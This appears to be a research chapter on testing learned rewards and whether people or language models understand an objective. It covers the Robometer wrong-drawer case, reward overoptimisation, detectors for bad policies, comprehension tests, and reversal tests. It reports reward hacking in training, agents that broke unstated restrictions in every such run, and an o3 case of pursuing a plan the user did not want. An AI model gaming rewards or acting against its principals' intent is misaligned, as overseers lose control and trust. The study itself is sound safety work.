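In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that passed the usual checks but trained a robot to open the wrong drawer. The model, Robometer, scores images of a robot against a written instruction, in this case to open the middle drawer. The researchers trained one set of robot policies on Robometer's scores and another on a simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

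| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognize. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. As with verifiers, the overall error rate did not reveal an error that training could exploit.

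Under the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty, success and wrong-drawer failures can both become more common. With made-up scores of 1 for success, 0.9 for the wrong drawer and 0 for other failures, and with $\beta = 1$, the policy's success rate rises from 17% to 31% and its wrong-drawer rate rises from 14% to 23%. Both rates rise because the failures that score 0 become less common, even though the reward ranks success highest.

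A test that checks only whether success scores highest would miss this. The test should also compare opening the wrong drawer with doing nothing, which most people would consider no worse. Luo and colleagues' check uses the untrained policy's attempts to test whether a given failure scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. It predicted correctly in all nine studies they ran it on. In a block-stacking task, it correctly identified the only one of three arrangements in which training would make the robot stack the wrong block more often (the rate rose from 20% to 69%). Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by scoring altered images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place.

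Even a varied test set may not include the kinds of outputs a strong optimizer will find. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that average scores on held-out data miss errors among the highest-scoring outputs, where errors affect training most. In most of Pan and colleagues' environments, the faulty reward was positively correlated with the true one, yet optimizing it could still lower the true reward. The correlation was also lower for trained agents than for the same agents early in training.

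A fixed test set also becomes less relevant as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit a reward model to the initial policy's outputs, then use it to score outputs that become less like those as training continues. The paper proposes retraining the reward model periodically, giving more weight to examples the current policy is likely to produce. Developers could similarly update their test set of known rankings by adding recent outputs.

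### Trial runs and ways to stop

A short training run can reveal outcomes that nobody thought to test. Developers need to judge the run by the agent's behavior or by a measure other than the reward.

A good trial result does not prove that a learned reward is correct. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A during the trial, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. A bad result can also be misleading, since the training algorithm may have failed to optimize a good reward.

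Trial runs are least reliable when the agent is still weak. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly on a different reward, and compares the copies on a common measure. In a simulated cabinet task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent credit for partial progress, although a different reward worked best later. Training on the task's intended reward from the start reached a peak success rate of 21.5%, compared with 38.9% when the agent first learned from the partial-progress reward. A sound reward can therefore score poorly in an early trial. A trial meant to find a reversed sign works better with an agent that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because its success rate can then rise or fall.

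Developers also need a way to stop a full run that goes wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy that performed acceptably. Given one bad policy and one acceptable policy, their detectors rated the bad one as more suspicious up to 88.9% of the time on some tasks, compared with 50% for guessing, but each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. A simpler precaution is to have a person rank a few new outputs at regular intervals, and to pause training if the reward ranks them in a clearly different order.

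## Checking that a person or a language model has understood the objective

When an objective exists only as a sentence, its author has to question whoever received it, because there is no function to run on made-up outcomes. A comprehension test checks, before optimization begins, whether a person or model understands the objective as its author meant it. There are four main kinds of test.

| Test | What the call-centre manager asks for | What it can catch | What it can miss |
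|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The objective in the tool's own words | A misheard number, or a direction that the tool states wrongly | A term that the tool repeats but misunderstands |
| Factual question | Whether the figure should rise or fall, and which calls count | Errors on the points the manager asks about | Errors on points that seem too obvious to ask about |
| Outcome choice | Which of two days did better on the metric | A wrong direction or referent, even behind a good description | Mistakes about how to bring the better day about |
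| Trial task | The best of three old rotas, installed in a copy of the scheduling system | Errors in turning the objective into action | Errors that appear only in longer or unfamiliar work |

Suppose the manager has written that abandonment is 12% and should fall, but the tool takes "abandonment" to mean calls that staff cut off. The tool still restates the objective correctly as "reduce the abandonment rate from 12%" and correctly answers that the figure should go down. Asking it who ends an abandoned call would expose the error, but the manager may never ask, because they know only one meaning of the word.

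An outcome choice can expose the error if the manager describes the days without using the word "abandonment".

| Day | Callers who hang up in the queue | Calls that staff cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5% | 4% |
| Tuesday | 20% | 1% |
| Wednesday | 5% | 1% |
| Thursday | 20% | 4% |

The manager asks which of Monday and Tuesday did better on abandonment, then asks the same about Wednesday and Thursday.

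| How the tool reads the objective | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer callers hanging up (correct) | Monday | Wednesday |
| More callers hanging up | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Fewer calls cut off by staff | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| More calls cut off by staff | Monday | Thursday |

The tool picks Tuesday and fails. The second pair alone would not have revealed the problem, because Wednesday is better on both measures. Each of the four readings gives a different combination of answers, so the two questions together show which reading the tool has. A tool that guesses would pass both questions one time in four, and five such questions one time in 32.

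The trial task tests what the tool does after it answers the questions. Suppose the three old rotas lost 5%, 12% and 20% of callers. A tool can answer every question correctly and still install the rota that lost 20%, for example because its code sorts the rotas from highest to lowest loss and takes the first.

### Read-backs, teach-backs and quizzes

Pilots and air traffic controllers use a strict form of restatement called read-back. The pilot repeats a clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. This catches a misheard altitude, but the pilot and controller can still understand the same words differently. Before the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, the co-pilot of a KLM jet read back his route clearance and added that the plane was "now at take-off". He apparently meant that the plane was already moving, but the controller understood that it was in position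 and waiting.

In medicine, teach-back means asking patients to explain in their own words or show what they will do at home. The choice matters because some patients can state an instruction but can't show how to follow it. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, asked 395 patients about the labels on pill bottles. Among those with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only 35% could show how many tablets that made in a day.

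Armies use the back-brief, in which subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out a mission. The commander learns more from this than from hearing the aim restated, because an officer who understands the aim may still have chosen a plan that would defeat it. Support for back-briefs seems to come more from experience than from controlled trials.

To test the instructions used in economics experiments, Freeman, Kimbrough and colleagues (*Instructions*, 2018) gave people a single decision in which one choice clearly earned the most money, so any other choice was probably a mistake. Mistakes were common when people received plain, fairly standard instructions. Some combinations of methods for reinforcing the instructions, such as quizzes, removed about half of the mistakes. Even a careful experimenter will therefore probably have some confused participants.

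A quiz can raise the share of participants who understand a payment rule by teaching them or by screening out those who don't understand it. Suppose 60 out of 100 participants understand the rule at first. Explaining each wrong answer might raise that number to 80. Sending home everyone who fails would leave about 60 people who already understood the rule. Freeman and colleagues reviewed laboratory experiments published in six economics journals between 2011 and 2016, and often could not tell whether a quiz was meant to teach or only to measure understanding.

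Longer explanations may not help. Bigoni and Dragone (2011), in *An experiment on experimental instructions*, varied the instructions for a public-goods game and found that extra length did not significantly improve understanding. Short on-screen instructions improved it if people had to enter something before they could continue. Even then, a quiz tests only the points its questions cover. Many players in the public-goods studies passed the entry questions and still misunderstood how to earn the most.

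### Whether language models ask

A person who notices that an instruction is incomplete can ask about it, which often makes a formal test unnecessary. Language models can also ask about incomplete instructions, but they often don't.

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) removed the metric from the instructions for 61 machine-learning competitions and left the data and scoring unchanged. Five models worked on each competition with the metric stated, with it omitted, and with it omitted but with a chance to ask one question before starting. Another model that had the right answer replied.

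| Model | Pursued a different metric: no question allowed | One question allowed | Score: metric stated | Metric omitted | Omitted, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 3% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 0% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

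Asking one question recovered nearly all of the lost score. Without it, the models also submitted something like a constant prediction in 8% to 49% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the stronger models, did so in a third of its runs. Stoisser and colleagues did not count reversed metrics separately, so these figures don't show how often a model gets the direction wrong. In one of their examples, the model gave yes-or-no answers where the hidden metric rewarded correctly ranked probabilities.

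The models were poor at judging when to ask. Under a prompt that discouraged needless questions, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing metric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of the competitions. A more permissive prompt led the models to ask about complete tasks too, often about matters of style or things the instructions already covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception on a second set of tasks, where the instructions didn't make clear which column of a table to predict. Under the prompt that discouraged needless questions, it asked for clarification on 94% of these tasks and on none of the clear ones.

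Newer models have the same weakness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in 20,160 runs on 48 tasks. The researchers paired each model with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much an answer would have helped from the same system's results on the complete version of the task.

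| Instructions | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal open to several readings | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Restrictions unclear | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped far more when the goal was missing than when it had several readings. The likely reason is that an agent with no goal has to stop, while an agent with a plausible reading can carry on, and a vague remark about abandonment leaves a tool in the second position. The last row is worse. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with missing restrictions but broke a restriction every time, and the small estimated gain implies that they asked a question in only about 4% of those runs. (Some of the restrictions were ones that nobody could have guessed, so this partly measures how often agents ask for permission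 in general.)

The harness also made a large difference to how often agents asked for clarification. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A manager who tests a model in a chat window may therefore learn little about how it will behave inside a scheduling system.

Questions also help less when they come late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often at least one of three attempts at a task succeeded when the missing goal was supplied at different points. On a set of tool-use tasks, the rate was 0.80 with complete instructions and 0.40 without the goal. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through gave 0.78, but supplying it at 30% gave only 0.50, and by 70% it no longer helped. On a set of office tasks where the models could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2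 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, with the first question coming on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The sets of tasks were small, but the results favour testing an agent's understanding before it starts rather than waiting for it to ask.

Asking more questions does not always improve results. In *LHAW* (2026), a tool for questioning the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate on incomplete programming tasks by 22 points, to 91%, but did not improve Sonnet 4.5's, which was already 79%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions increases. It describes a small model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user can answer. This model matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Training can also improve the decision whether to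 ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was needed in about 84% of all cases.

### A reversal test

A tool that lowers abandonment when told to may be following the instruction, or it may lower abandonment regardless of what it is told. A tester can distinguish these cases by giving the tool the same task three times, with the direction stated, omitted and reversed. Nobody seems to have published such a test for agents that optimize a metric, so what follows is a proposal.

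The percentages below are invented. They give the share of runs in which each tool tries to lower the metric.

| Tool | Told that lower is better | Told nothing | Told that higher is better | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 90% | 6% | Follows the stated direction |
| B | 96% | 95% | 91% | Follows its usual assumption |
| C | 8% | 50% | 95% | Takes the statement backwards |
| D | 52% | 50% | 49% | Doesn't use the direction |

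Subtracting the third percentage from the first gives a measure that works like Youden's J. It is 90 points for tool A, close to zero for B and D, and −87 for C. Ordinary testing uses only the first column, where A and B look identical. B is safe when the metric is abandonment but would be dangerous with a metric that its manager wants to move in an unusual direction.

The inverted version needs a believable reason, because an assistant that reads "higher abandonment is better" may suspect a typo and would be right to ask. The manager could explain that the rota is for simulating a terrible day to train new staff. Another option is to use a metric for which either higher or lower values could reasonably be better, such as the share of calls that staff transfer to a colleague.

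The test should also include the tool's first proposals, made before any scores come back. Otherwise, a selector that keeps only improvements could hide the fact that the proposer has the direction wrong. The test also needs many runs, because 20 runs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

The closest published experiment is about grading. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade text on an ordinary scale, where 5 meant excellent, and on a reversed scale, where 1 meant excellent. They converted the reversed grades back to the ordinary scale and counted how often the two sets of grades matched. They also repeated the ordinary grading, because a model may grade the same text differently on the same scale.

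| Model, grading summaries | Same grade when repeated | Same grade when reversed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |

Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of model and task, across five sets of tasks. Without repeated grading as a baseline, GPT-5.4 and Gemma would have looked equally sensitive to the reversal, so a reversal test for agents needs the same baseline.

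Despite these disagreements, the models mostly followed the direction of the new labels. The two scales ranked the summarizing systems similarly, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, whereas a model that ignored the new labels would have reversed the ranking and given a correlation of −1. The unusual numbering did distort individual grades, though. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports something similar for five models. Changing a scale's format, range or sign moved about 20% of texts into a different category, and toxicity ratings were especially sensitive to the sign.

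Another experiment reversed the scores an agent sees but left its instructions unchanged. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, showed models their own earlier attempts at a task along with a reward for each. The attempts helped, but Qwen-3.5-9B improved almost as much when the researchers flipped the rewards so that the best attempts had the lowest scores. In a separate comparison covering six models, true rewards beat both flipped and random ones in only 14 of 360 cases. This count may understate the effect of rewards, because ties counted as no effect.

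Ignoring the flipped rewards was arguably sensible, since most of the tasks asked for a working program and the models could infer what that meant without a score. A reversal test should therefore state the inverted direction in words. If only the numbers change, a tool may infer the usual goal from the rest of the task, and the test will be weak evidence of whether it can follow an unusual one.

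Evidence on whether models accept an unusual meaning is mixed. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 logic and circuit problems, many of which redefine a familiar operator. It describes models using the operator's ordinary meaning despite the new definition, and filling gaps with assumptions instead of asking. But in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a model learned from the prompt that "letter" meant "mouse", then completed a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of "letter" rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of "mouse" fell from 18% to 2%. A manager who uses "abandonment" in an unusual sense should therefore define it, then test whether the definition had any effect.

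### Right answers followed by the wrong behaviour

An agent may pass a comprehension test and still act on a different interpretation of its objective. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and they misclassified more than a quarter of examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

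This is the clearest evidence that a model can restate an objective correctly and still make choices that don't fit it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current failure rates are probably lower. A second finding is harder to dismiss because it also counts against more demanding tests. When models had to classify several examples correctly as well as give a definition, those that passed did only modestly better on further examples.

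Mancoridis and colleagues explain this by pointing out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the error. The two questions about Monday to Thursday depend on the same assumption. They identify the tool's reading if it is one of the four in the table and stays the same. A tool that counts only calls lost before noon, or whose reading changes with the wording of the question, could answer both correctly.

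An agent can also lose its correct understanding of the objective during the work. GPT-4o mini at first managed two quantities well but later let one rise far above its target, so it would presumably have passed any test given at the start. Repeating the test halfway through may remind the agent of its objective and so correct the misunderstanding the test was meant to detect. With a language model, though not with a person, the manager can avoid this by copying the whole conversation and questioning only the copy.

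Even an imperfect test is useful after something goes wrong, because it narrows the possible causes. Suppose the tool passes and then guts the evening shift. Without a test, the manager would have thought a misreading from the start as likely as all other explanations together. If a tool that misreads the objective passes an outcome-choice test 10% of the time, and one that reads it correctly passes 95% of the time, the probability of an initial misreading falls to

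$$\frac{0.5\times 0.10}{0.5\times 0.10 + 0.5\times 0.95} \approx 10\%$$

A restatement is easier to pass. If 80% of misreading tools could manage it, the probability would fall only to about 46%.

Bartling and colleagues used a passed comprehension test to rule out misunderstanding as the whole explanation of the endowment effect, but the test did not show what the explanation was.

The manager can also question a copy of the tool from the moment it cut the shift. If the copy now wrongly picks the day when more callers hung up, the tool had stopped understanding the objective correctly by then, and restating it at intervals may help. If the copy still picks the right day, the manager should check whether the tool expected the cut to reduce hang-ups. If it expected them to rise, the tool was much like o3 when o3 admitted that its plan was not what the user wanted, and explaining the metric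 again is unlikely to change what the tool does.
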